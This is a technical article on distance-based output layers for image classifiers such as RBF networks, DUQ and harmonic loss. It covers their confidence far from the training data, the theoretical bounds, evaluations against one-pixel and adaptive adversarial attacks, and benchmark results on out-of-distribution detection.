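As before, when an input moves outward along almost any ray, the softmax of squared distances gives one class a probability that tends to 1. *Soft k-NN* (2020) obtains the same saturation for a fixed input by multiplying all the squared distances by a number β and letting β grow. Gaussian kernel values all shrink to 0 as the input moves outward, so if they are used as logits, the probability of each of the K classes tends to 1/K.

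Dividing the kernel values by their sum gives back the softmax of squared distances, as *Improving Sample Efficiency with Normalized RBF Kernels* (2020) points out for the case of one Gaussian center per class. The paper also considers the kernel 1/(‖z − c_k‖² + δ), with a small constant δ. Normalizing this kernel causes much less overconfidence. At (10, 30) with δ = 1, class 2 gets a share of only 0.35, because the ratio of the squared distances, 922.5 and 942.5, is close to 1. So the overconfidence comes from combining normalization with the Gaussian's very fast decay.

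A softmax of kernel values gives 0.33 both at the origin, where three classes tie, and at (10, 30), where nothing is nearby. Raw kernel values distinguish these cases. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) compares two rejection rules on a toy dataset with two input dimensions and three classes. Rejecting inputs with a softmax confidence below 0.9 removed only strips along the borders between classes and left large empty regions accepted. A threshold on the distance to the nearest center rejected the empty regions as well.

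Kernel values also need rescaling before they can serve as logits, because they lie between 0 and 1. With ten classes, softmax confidence is highest when one value is 1 and the other nine are 0, which gives e/(e + 9), or 0.23. With 1,000 classes the maximum is 0.003. Networks of this kind therefore learn multipliers for their kernel values. A multiplier of 10 raises the maximum for ten classes to 0.9996.

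### How far is far enough?

Hein and colleagues prove how quickly such a network becomes unsure. Their Theorem 3.2 covers a radial basis network, which computes its logits as weighted sums of kernel values:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

The points x_l are the centers, in their case the training examples, and α_kl is the learned weight of center l for class k. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest center, and let α be the largest value of Σ_l |α_il − α_kl| over all pairs of classes i and k. If

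r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(α / log(1 + Kε))

then every class has a softmax probability between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε.

The proof starts from the fact that every kernel value is at most exp(−γr²). Two logits can therefore differ by at most α·exp(−γr²), which is no larger than log(1 + Kε) by the condition on r. Each term exp(f_i − f_k) in the softmax then lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε, so every probability is within ε of 1/K.

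If a network has ten classes with one center each and a multiplier of 10, any two classes differ in two weights, each by 10, so α is 20. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is log(20/0.0953), or 5.35, and the radius is about 2.3. The network's confidence is 0.9996 at a center if the other centers are far away, and at most 0.11 at any point more than 2.3 units from every center. The radius grows slowly with the weights because it depends on the logarithm of α, so a multiplier of 1,000 raises it only to 3.2. Reducing γ has a larger effect because the radius grows as 1/√γ.

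### Far in pixels, far in features

In Theorem 3.2, x is the input itself. When a deep extractor replaces x with a feature vector z, the guarantee applies to inputs whose feature vectors are far from the centers. An input can be very unlike the training data and still have a feature vector that isn't far from them. For example, a single ReLU unit maps both −1 and −1,000,000 to 0, so they get the same score. Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a network can map inputs it should reject to accepted parts of the feature space, though they consider this uncommon.

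*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) uses the theorem of Hein and colleagues to explain why deep prototype networks detect unfamiliar images well. These networks compare features with learned prototypes, so the theorem supports this explanation only if the feature extractor sends unfamiliar images far from the prototypes. The paper also mentions a network that detects such images well with a similarity measure other than a radial basis function.

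Hein and colleagues called a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, solved it by measuring distance on the pixels. They keep an ordinary ReLU classifier with softmax probabilities p_k(x) and add two density models, each a mixture of 100 Gaussians. One, p_in, describes the training images and the other, p_out, a broad collection of other images. With equal weight on the two, the final probability of class k is

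(p_k(x) · p_in(x) + p_out(x)/K) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

Where training images are much more likely than others, this is close to the softmax probability. Because the Gaussians in p_out are wider, p_out is much larger than the other density far from all the data, and the result tends to 1/K, but the predicted class never changes.

The same formula limits the confidence throughout a ball around any chosen image. For each of five datasets, Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images and computed balls in which their own network's confidence could not exceed 1.1/K. They then searched the same balls for images that would fool other methods. For softmax confidence, they found an image in every ball that scored as more familiar than the median real image. They had the same success with Mahalanobis distance to the class means in feature space, so an input that is little more than noise can still have features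 close to a class mean.

The guarantee lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by at most 0.2 on the other four datasets. It doesn't help much with realistic images, which are not far from the training data in pixel space. The method distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.953 for a network simply trained to be unsure about the same collection of other images.

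A guarantee for inputs far from the training data doesn't require a density model. Rashid and colleagues prove one for ReLU networks with their extra class, and *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) proves that its joint classifier also becomes less confident as inputs move away from that data.

### A bound on the change that alters a prediction

Hess and colleagues also connect distance with robustness, meaning resistance to small changes in the input that alter the prediction. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the extractor, so that two inputs a distance t apart have feature vectors at most L·t apart. Suppose the network assigns x to class k, and a change Δ produces an input that it assigns to class l. If z and z′ are the feature vectors before and after the change, Theorem 2 states that

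‖Δ‖ ≥ (‖c_l − c_k‖ − ‖z′ − c_l‖ − ‖z − c_k‖) / L

This follows from the triangle inequality. The path from c_k to z to z′ to c_l can't be shorter than the straight line from c_k to c_l, and the segment from z to z′ has length at most L‖Δ‖.

Changing the predicted class can take a larger movement in feature space from a point far from the centroid than from the centroid itself. The feature vector (10, 30) is 4.5 units from the nearest border between classes, while c_2 is only 1.1 units from one. Yet (10, 30) is so far from c_2 that the bound is negative and rules nothing out. Hess and colleagues conclude that a network is more robust if it maps inputs close to their centroids, but this doesn't follow for the predicted class alone.

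Closeness starts to matter when the network can reject inputs. Hess and colleagues call an input an outlier if its largest Gauss-confidence is below 1/K, because a softmax confidence can't fall below that value. With ten classes the threshold is 0.1, which corresponds to a distance of √(log 10), or 1.52. A change then produces an accepted wrong answer only if it brings the feature vector within 1.52 of the wrong class mean. If the original was within 1.52 of the right one and the two means are D apart,

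‖Δ‖ ≥ (D − 3.03) / L

For D = 10 this is 6.97/L. Without rejection, the feature vector only has to cross the border, so the guarantee halves to 3.48/L. But 1/K is an odd choice for a distance score, because it makes the accepted region around each class mean larger when there are more classes.

Calculating the bound requires a value for L. Hess and colleagues note that computing the smallest valid L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, and that existing methods can greatly overestimate it. They give no value for their own networks, so Theorem 2 shows what could improve robustness but doesn't guarantee it for any particular image. For classifiers without a deep extractor, *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives algorithms for computing the exact smallest change that alters a prediction, as well as lower bounds on it, for several ways of measuring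 change. Saralajew and colleagues also prove robustness guarantees for their own classifier, but extend them only to shallow radial basis classifiers.

### The one-pixel test

Hess and colleagues trained two kinds of deep network on CIFAR-10, three times each, and tailored every trained network. They then tried to fool each version by changing a single pixel in each of 500 test images.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes the method. Each candidate change has five numbers, two for the position of a pixel and three for its new color. The search starts with 400 random candidates, combines them into 400 new ones in each round, and keeps a new candidate if it does better than the one it would replace. It runs for up to 100 rounds and uses only the network's output scores, not its weights or gradients.

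| Network | Accuracy before tailoring | Accuracy after | Images fooled before | Images fooled after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, run 1 | 92.5% | 92.7% | 52% | 13% |
| VGG16, run 2 | 93.0% | 93.1% | 44% | 16% |
| VGG16, run 3 | 92.8% | 93.0% | 52% | 18% |
| ResNet18, run 1 | 94.4% | 94.2% | 34% | 5% |
| ResNet18, run 2 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 33% | 7% |
| ResNet18, run 3 | 95.0% | 94.8% | 34% | 7% |

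Tailoring cut the share of fooled images from 33–52% to 5–18% and barely changed accuracy. Even with only 500 images, a rate of 7% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the drop.

It is harder to tell what does explain it, because tailoring changes the features and the output score together, and the experiment has no network with only one of these changes. The outlier rule may also contribute. The paper's discussion suggests that a changed prediction counts as a success only if its confidence exceeds 0.1. A softmax confidence over ten classes practically always exceeds that, so only the Gauss networks could benefit from the rule.

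The search may work less well on raw kernel values. Su and colleagues search for pixel changes that raise the score of a chosen wrong class in their CIFAR-10 tests, and for changes that lower the score of the true class in their ImageNet tests. With softmax, lowering one class's probability raises the total probability of the others. With raw kernel values, a pixel change can move the feature vector away from the true class mean without moving it nearer to any other, and a search that lowers the true class's score would still favor that change. Hess and colleagues don't say which version of the search they used.

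One-pixel changes are also a narrow test. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) observes that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

The Gauss-confidence was a weak warning of successful attacks. It averaged between 0.49 and 0.70 on the fooled images, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 on the whole test set. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a distance of 0.71, so many of the altered images were quite close to the wrong class mean. The test-set averages are also well below the networks' accuracy, so the score is underconfident there on average.

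Hess and colleagues found something similar on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. As the shift grew, the Gauss network lost accuracy more slowly than the ordinary one, but its confidence in wrong answers rose toward 0.56, its average confidence on unaltered test digits. At large shifts, the score therefore no longer distinguishes a misclassified digit from an unaltered one.

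A network without an extractor behaves as the theory would suggest. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) applies the same method to a shallow radial basis network that measures distance directly on the pixels of MNIST digits. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. The paper's deep versions had high error even on the training set if they were resistant enough to the alterations.

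### Attacks made for distances

*Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) notes that a Gaussian has a very low derivative away from its center, which makes training difficult. The low derivative also makes gradient-based attacks difficult. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−‖z − c_k‖²) rounds to exactly 0 beyond a distance of about 10, so an attack that uses its gradient has no direction to follow. An attacker can avoid this problem by working with distances directly, because the logarithm of the score is −‖z − c_k‖², whose gradient doesn't vanish far from the center.

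A closely related method failed such a test. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained features to gather around preset centers, one per class, and reported much better robustness in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. Their network picks the class with the nearest center, as a Gauss network does. The main difference is that a Gauss network takes its centers from the class means.

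*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a new evaluation. The original tests had applied a softmax to the negative distances and tried to increase the cross-entropy. But the largest of these logits was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which makes the cross-entropy very hard to optimize. Dividing the logits by a large constant already lowered the accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%, a sign that the defense owed part of its success to the choice of loss. The evaluators then dropped the softmax and simply minimized

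‖z − c_l‖²

for each wrong class l in turn. Without changing any pixel by more than 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, they brought the accuracy below 0.5%.

Hess and colleagues didn't run this kind of attack on their Gauss networks. The result for Pang and colleagues doesn't prove that it would succeed there, but the two designs are similar enough that the one-pixel figures can't count as evidence of general robustness.

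More careful tests have since found modest benefits from distance outputs. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) started from existing networks trained on altered images to make them robust, and replaced the linear output layer with distances to prototypes that combine a running class mean with the mean of the current batch. The batch means depend on which class the old output layer predicts for each image, so a small change in the input can make them jump. Wang warns that ordinary gradient attacks would then give a false impression of robustness, so the evaluation included attacks on smoother substitute networks and an attack that uses no gradients. Accuracy under attack rose by between 0.4 and 5.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while ordinary accuracy usually fell slightly. A plain distance output did worse, lowering accuracy under attack from 58.3%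 to 55.1% on one ImageNet network.

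## How are networks trained to output distances instead of softmax scores?

A Gauss network is first trained as an ordinary softmax network, then retrained to output distance scores. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues had already built a convolutional network that was trained on distances from the start, but researchers soon dropped the design in favor of softmax. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) attribute this to unstable centroids and to gradients that vanish far from the centroids.

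Centroids can become unstable when they move at the same time as the feature extractor, because each adjusts to an earlier state of the other. The vanishing gradients come from the shape of the Gaussian, which is almost flat far from its center. Suppose a training example should score 1 for its class but scores exp(−10), or about 0.00005, which is almost as wrong as possible. If the loss is the squared error (1 − score)², moving the example close enough to change the exponent from −10 to −9.9 lowers the loss by only about 0.00001, so training hardly corrects the error.

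### A yes-or-no question for each class

The method that van Amersfoort and colleagues propose, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), addresses both problems. It gives each class k the score

κ_k = exp(−‖W_k z − c_k‖² / (2mσ²))

where W_k is a matrix that belongs to class k, m is the number of coordinates of the centroid c_k, and σ sets how fast the score falls. Dividing by m turns the squared distance into an average per coordinate. In the image experiments σ is 0.1, so a typical difference of 0.1 per coordinate gives a score of 0.61, and a typical difference of 0.3 gives 0.01. The network picks the class with the largest score and uses that score as its confidence.

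Each class's matrix can discard features that don't matter for that class, while the extractor keeps them for the other classes. For CIFAR-10, DUQ uses ten matrices of 512 × 512 entries, or 2.6 million numbers, where an ordinary last layer has about 5,000. Expanding the squared distance for class k gives a term ‖W_k z‖², which differs between classes and so doesn't cancel when we compare them. As a result, the borders between classes can be curved. DUQ still picks the nearest centroid, but it measures the distance to each one in that class's own coordinates, and in general no linear layer can reproduce the result.

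The loss treats each score as the probability of a "yes" to the question whether the input belongs to class k:

loss = −Σ_k [y_k log κ_k + (1 − y_k) log(1 − κ_k)]

Here y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For the true class, −log κ_k is the squared distance divided by 2mσ², so the pull towards the correct centroid grows with distance. In the example above, changing the exponent from 10 to 9.9 now lowers the loss by 0.1, about 10,000 times as much as before. For a wrong class, −log(1 − κ_k) is large near that class's centroid and approaches zero far from it, where no correction is needed.

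Gradient descent adjusts the extractor and the matrices but not the centroids. After each batch of training examples, DUQ updates two running totals for each class and divides one by the other:

N_k ← ρN_k + (1 − ρ) × (number of examples of class k in the batch)

M_k ← ρM_k + (1 − ρ) × (sum of W_k z over those examples)

c_k = M_k / N_k

Each centroid c_k is a running mean of class k's features after multiplication by the matrix W_k. With ρ = 0.999, the value used in the image experiments, one unusual batch hardly moves it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues write that these centroids minimize the loss if everything else stays fixed, but this is true only of the loss's first term. The second term would also push c_k away from examples of other classes, though this effect is small once those examples score close to 0.

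Training under this loss still drives the centroids further out with every batch, so DUQ also needs weight decay.

### Inputs that land on the same features

The loss is lower when the extractor places training examples near the right centroid, but it doesn't constrain where other inputs land. An unfamiliar image may land far from all the centroids or right on top of one. Van Amersfoort and colleagues named the second outcome feature collapse, in which an unfamiliar input gets the same feature vector as a familiar one. This is different from neural collapse, which brings training examples of the same class together.

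They use a small example to show why ordinary training can lead to feature collapse. An input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is the sign of x₁, apart from a little noise. The best classifier ignores x₂, so it treats the input (1, 1000) like any other positive example, although x₂ is a thousand standard deviations from its mean. A doctor would want a warning if the numbers were medical measurements, but the classifier would be right to ignore x₂ if it were the temperature on a distant planet. The training data don't show which case applies, so any fix for feature collapse has to add an assumption about which changes in the input matter.

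*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a way to check for feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. Inputs with the same features have the same density under any model fitted to those features, so if the densities of the familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, none of the tested inputs has collapsed. Overlap doesn't prove collapse, however, because two different feature vectors on opposite sides of a class mean can have equal density.

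### The gradient penalty

DUQ tries to prevent feature collapse by keeping the scores sensitive to the input. It adds this term to the loss:

λ × (‖∇_x Σ_k κ_k‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇_x lists how fast the sum of the scores changes as each input number changes, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided, so it rises whether the gradient is longer or shorter than 1. A one-sided penalty would apply only to long gradients, so a network that gives the same output for every input would incur no penalty.

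van Amersfoort and colleagues compared the versions on the two moons dataset, which consists of two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. With the two-sided penalty, the network was confident near the crescents and unsure elsewhere. Without a penalty, or with a one-sided one, it was also confident in patches that stuck out far beyond the data.

They admit that they can't fully explain why this works. The penalty controls only the gradient of the summed scores, so it has no effect on changes at right angles to that gradient. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which leaves 3,071 independent directions in which the sum can stay flat. Besides encouraging sensitivity, the penalty discourages training images from landing exactly on their centroids. A Gaussian has zero slope at its center, so when an image sits exactly on its centroid and scores near 0 for the other classes, the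 gradient is close to zero and the penalty is close to λ.

A real guarantee would need a lower limit on how close two different inputs can come in feature space. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, study maps f that satisfy

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′, with L₁ above zero. Mathematicians call such maps bi-Lipschitz. The left-hand inequality rules out feature collapse and the right-hand one keeps the map smooth. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi point out that a penalty in the loss guarantees neither, because training may end without satisfying it. They build a network that satisfies both by design, with two parameters that set L₁ and L₂.

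An image classifier's extractor usually can't be bi-Lipschitz on all possible images. A ResNet18 turns 3,072 numbers into 512, and any continuous function that does this must send some different inputs to the same point. The best it can do is merge the right ones. van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried a reversible extractor, which loses no information. It worked well on the two moons dataset, but on larger problems they couldn't get both good accuracy and good uncertainty. They concluded that image classifiers work partly because they discard dimensions.

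### What DUQ achieved in 2020

van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUQ on two pairs of datasets that were considered difficult at the time. The table gives the AUROC for telling the familiar test images from the unfamiliar ones. The ensembles consist of five softmax networks trained separately, with their predictions averaged.

| Method | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- |
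| Single softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ without penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |

The improvement seems to have different causes on the two datasets. On FashionMNIST, nearly all of it comes from the distance output, since DUQ reaches 0.948 without any penalty. The extra 0.007 with the penalty is about the size of the variation between runs, and a penalty with λ = 1 lowered the AUROC to 0.934. On CIFAR-10, DUQ did worse than softmax without the penalty and better with it. van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the images within each CIFAR-10 class vary more, which makes the extractor more likely to merge different inputs.

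For the test to be fair, the penalty weight λ can't be chosen on the unfamiliar data used for scoring. For FashionMNIST, the researchers chose λ using a third dataset, NotMNIST. For CIFAR-10, they chose the value that best separated the network's right answers from its wrong ones on held-out familiar images, which requires no unfamiliar data.

The main doubt about distance outputs had been whether they could match softmax in accuracy. Without the penalty, DUQ did so on both datasets. With the penalty, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.2%, compared with 94.1% for softmax and 95.2% for the ensemble. One pass through the training data took 103 seconds with the penalty, 27 without it, and 21 for softmax. Training with the penalty therefore took about five times as long as training a softmax network, and nearly as long as training five networks. Once trained, a DUQ network is only 25% slower than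 a softmax network and about four times faster than the ensemble.

### Probabilities from inverse distances

DUQ doesn't normalize its scores. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, keep the normalization and replace the Gaussian with a power of the distance. Their network learns a centroid c_k for each class and computes

p_k = ‖z − c_k‖^(−n) / Σ_j ‖z − c_j‖^(−n)

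The power n is fixed before training, and the loss is −log p_y for the true class y, as in ordinary training. With n = 2, p is the normalized inverse kernel from the previous section with δ = 0.

Multiplying all the distances by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged, a property that Baek and colleagues call scale invariance. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) adds that features and centroids must grow together for this to hold, since lengthening z alone changes the probabilities.

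The harmonic loss also has a finite optimum. Because p_k equals 1 when the feature vector is exactly at c_k, the loss can reach zero without the weights growing indefinitely, as they do under softmax loss. In the earlier example with one feature and centroids at −1 and 1, moving an input of the second class from 1 to 3 lowered its softmax loss, but it raises the harmonic loss with n = 2 from 0 to 0.22. The harmonic loss therefore pulls inputs onto their centroids, whereas the softmax loss is low wherever they are well inside the border. The location of the centroids is also no longer ambiguous, because class k has probability 1 only at c_k.

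### Why the harmonic confidence fades

Far from all the centroids, the harmonic probabilities of the K classes all approach 1/K. Let r be the length of z, and let R be the length of the longest centroid. By the triangle inequality, every distance from z to a centroid lies between r − R and r + R, so the ratio of any two distances tends to 1 as r grows. The ratio of two classes' probabilities is the n-th power of such a ratio, so it also tends to 1.

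The table shows whether this holds for the three-class example and compares it with softmax. The power of 28 is the one Baek and colleagues use for a language model.

| Feature vector | Softmax | Harmonic, n = 2 | Harmonic, n = 28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−0.5, 1.5), which is c_2 | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| (10, 30) | 0.99995 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| (100, 300) | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

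At (1, 3), for instance, the probability of class 2 with n = 2 is (1/4.5) / (1/6.5 + 1/4.5 + 1/18.5), or 0.52.

With a large power n, confidence falls more slowly as z moves away from the centroids. Suppose no two centroids are more than D apart, and the nearest one is n × D away from z. Every other centroid is then at most (1 + 1/n) times as far away, and the n-th power of that factor is always below e, or 2.72. The confidence therefore can't exceed e/(e + K − 1), which is 0.23 for ten classes. With n = 28, this limit applies only when the nearest centroid is at least 28D away. An unfamiliar image that lands between the clusters or just outside them may still get a confidence near 1. Like a softmax of kernel values, the harmonic score also can't distinguish an input that is far from every centroid from one that is tied between classes.

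### What the harmonic loss has shown in practice

Baek and colleagues wanted interpretable networks and faster learning, and did not measure confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, they set n = 1 and trained small networks on five artificial tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo 31. On the addition task, the harmonic version of a simple network almost always arranged the numbers in a clean circle, which the softmax version often failed to do. Across the five tasks, harmonic networks needed as much training data as softmax networks or less, and they showed less grokking, a long delay between fitting the training data and getting new cases right.

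On MNIST, a single layer applied directly to the pixels reached 92.49% accuracy with the harmonic loss and 92.50% with softmax. The harmonic weights looked like blurred digits, as expected if each class's weight vector is a centroid. A small GPT-2 language model trained with the harmonic loss ended with a validation loss of 3.146, compared with 3.159 for the standard version. The harmonic model used a learning rate ten times as high, so the loss function may not explain all of that small gap.

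One claimed advantage of the harmonic layer over softmax doesn't hold. Baek and colleagues placed five points in a plane, each from a different class, with one point in the middle of the other four. The harmonic layer classified them all and the softmax layer couldn't, which they attribute to the middle point not being linearly separable. But their softmax layer had no biases. A harmonic layer picks the nearest centroid, so the borders between its classes are flat, and a linear layer with the centroids c_k as weights and −½‖c_k‖² as biases has the same borders. The harmonic loss changes the confidence and the course of training, but it doesn't make new decision regions possible.

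Miller-Golub and colleagues replaced the Euclidean distance with eight others and tested them on five image datasets and several language models. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between z and c_k, gave the best overall balance of accuracy, structure in the features and energy use. Ordinary cross-entropy was still strongly competitive on TinyImageNet, the hardest image dataset. Cosine distance also did well for BERT and GPT, but no distance gave a satisfactory trade-off for a Qwen-style model.

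Cosine distance performed best, but it is a poor choice for confidence far from the data because it ignores the length of z. In the three-class example with n = 2, every point on the ray through (1, 3) gets a confidence of 0.79, including (10, 30). Distances based on a norm, such as Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate, do lead to a confidence of 1/K, by the same argument as for Euclidean distance.

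### Distance-aware networks after DUQ

Most successors of DUQ drop the gradient penalty and constrain the layers of the extractor instead. They usually use spectral normalization, which rescales a layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. It is most useful in residual networks, whose blocks compute x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most L, with L below 1, the whole block multiplies them by between 1 − L and 1 + L. The block therefore can't map two different inputs to the same output. Unlike the gradient penalty, this bound holds for differences in every direction.

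The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the factors multiply. For eight blocks with L = 0.5, it only ensures that the network changes distances by a factor between 0.004 and 26. The upper limit is also loose in practice. When Kinoshita and Toyoizumi fitted the line y = 50x with a spectrally normalized network, the error vanished only once they allowed a slope of about 100.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe three designs that combine such an extractor with different outputs. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training examples. It outputs a distribution over logits for each input, and greater uncertainty makes the final probabilities less extreme. Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) also uses a Gaussian process but approximates it differently.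 Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the softmax layer to identify ambiguous inputs and fits Gaussians to the features to identify unfamiliar ones.

A model with a Gaussian process as its output layer still needs a suitable feature extractor. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), which introduced DUE, a version with an ordinary feed-forward extractor made confident predictions far from the two moons data, while one with a spectrally normalized residual network did so only near the data.

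*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) removes the need for a residual network and compares features with a set of learned prototypes. It reports better results than earlier methods and no feature collapse, but its main stated limitation is the lack of a deep theoretical understanding of feature collapse.

### Larger datasets

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg give DUQ, DDU and DUE their top rating for OOD detection, the same as ensembles. The evidence they cite is the paper that introduced DDU. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) report less favorable results in *probly*, a newer, independent comparison for which they reimplemented 23 methods and ran them under the same conditions. The table shows the AUROC for "near" unfamiliar images, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which don't.

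| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single softmax network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

DUQ beat softmax in 2020 but did slightly worse than softmax in a later comparison. The two comparisons used different unfamiliar datasets, so both results can be right, but DUQ's advantage clearly doesn't carry over to every test. DDU beat softmax on CIFAR-10 and performed about as well as the ensemble. On ImageNet, it was slightly ahead on images far from the training data and well behind on images near it.

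Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) left DUQ out of the ImageNet tests in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* because of memory and stability problems. DUQ needs a lot of memory because it has a separate matrix for each class. With 1,000 classes and 512 features, the matrices alone would hold 262 million numbers.

Training can be unstable even on much smaller problems. Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a network's outputs are used repeatedly to choose the examples that people should label next. On CIFAR-10, DUQ did better than a softmax network whose examples were chosen by the gap between its two highest probabilities. On a 26-class dataset of handwritten letter measurements, DUQ's accuracy averaged 20% over the rounds, while a softmax network with randomly chosen examples reached 93%.

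Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether 18 methods could detect ImageNet photographs with mild corruption, such as noise or blur. DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. When they repeated their experiments on CIFAR-10, the methods ranked substantially differently on nine of thirteen tasks, so success on the small images used to test DUQ and its successors is weak evidence that a method will work on larger ones.

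### Gradual shift

Unfamiliar data often differ from the training data only by degree, such as when fog thickens on a road. The classes still apply, and a useful score should fall as the network starts to make mistakes. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, using images corrupted in 15 ways at five levels of severity. They also tested segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, on corrupted street photographs and on simulated drives with changing daylight and rain.

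In the next table, the AUROC measures how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones across all levels of shift.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street photographs | Simulated drives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
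| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

Postels and colleagues attribute DUQ's failure on CIFAR-100 to its moving centroids, which become very noisy with 100 classes and few images of each. Unstable centroids, already a problem in the 1990s, recurred when the number of classes grew.

SNGP was the best of the distance-aware methods. Postels and colleagues write that it consistently outperformed softmax entropy, although it was marginally behind in their own results on the simulated drives. They suggest that it did well because its uncertainty comes from its predictions. DDU's density score depends only on where an input lies in feature space, and an input can lie in an unusual place and still be easy to classify. On the simulated drives, this score was worse than guessing. The test is slightly unfair to DDU, which also has a softmax output for ambiguous inputs, but it shows that the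 density score can't substitute for an estimate of the chance of a mistake.

Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraints on networks trained on MNIST and tested them on rotated digits. For DUQ, stronger gradient penalties went with worse uncertainty estimates, with a correlation of −0.83 between penalty strength and quality. If these scores worked because the network is sensitive to its input, stronger constraints should have helped, at least up to a point. The researchers suspect the problem is the distance that the constraints preserve. This is Euclidean distance between images, which is a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change it more, by this measure, than replacing a small object in it.

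## Why is a distance score not a probability?

A Gaussian kernel score lies between 0 and 1 and is high for inputs that resemble the training data, but a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance. It could be read as the chance of several different events, and the probabilities of those events can differ enormously for the same input.

### Four quantities

For an input with feature vector z, the class probability p(k | z) is the share of class k among in-distribution inputs with those features. The class density p(z | k) measures how concentrated the feature vectors of class k are around z. The overall density p(z) is the sum of the class densities, each weighted by how common its class is. The probability that the input came from the same source as the training data, P(in | z), is a different quantity from all three. Densities aren't probabilities and can exceed 1. For example, a single Gaussian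 feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of 4.0 at its mean.

The table continues the three-class example, with equally common Gaussian classes of variance 1 around the centroids.

| Feature vector | Probability of class 2 | Density of class 2 | Overall density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−0.5, 1.5), which is c_2 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.062 |
| (1, 3) | 0.73 | 0.017 | 0.0077 |
| (10, 30) | 0.99995 | about 10^−201 | about 10^−202 |

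P(in | z) has no column because nothing in the example determines it.

Softmax estimates the probability of each class. The estimate is good if the network fits the training distribution well, and it applies only to inputs from that distribution.

A Gaussian kernel score is (π/γ)^(d/2) times the density of class k if the features of that class form a Gaussian cloud with variance 1/(2γ) in every direction.

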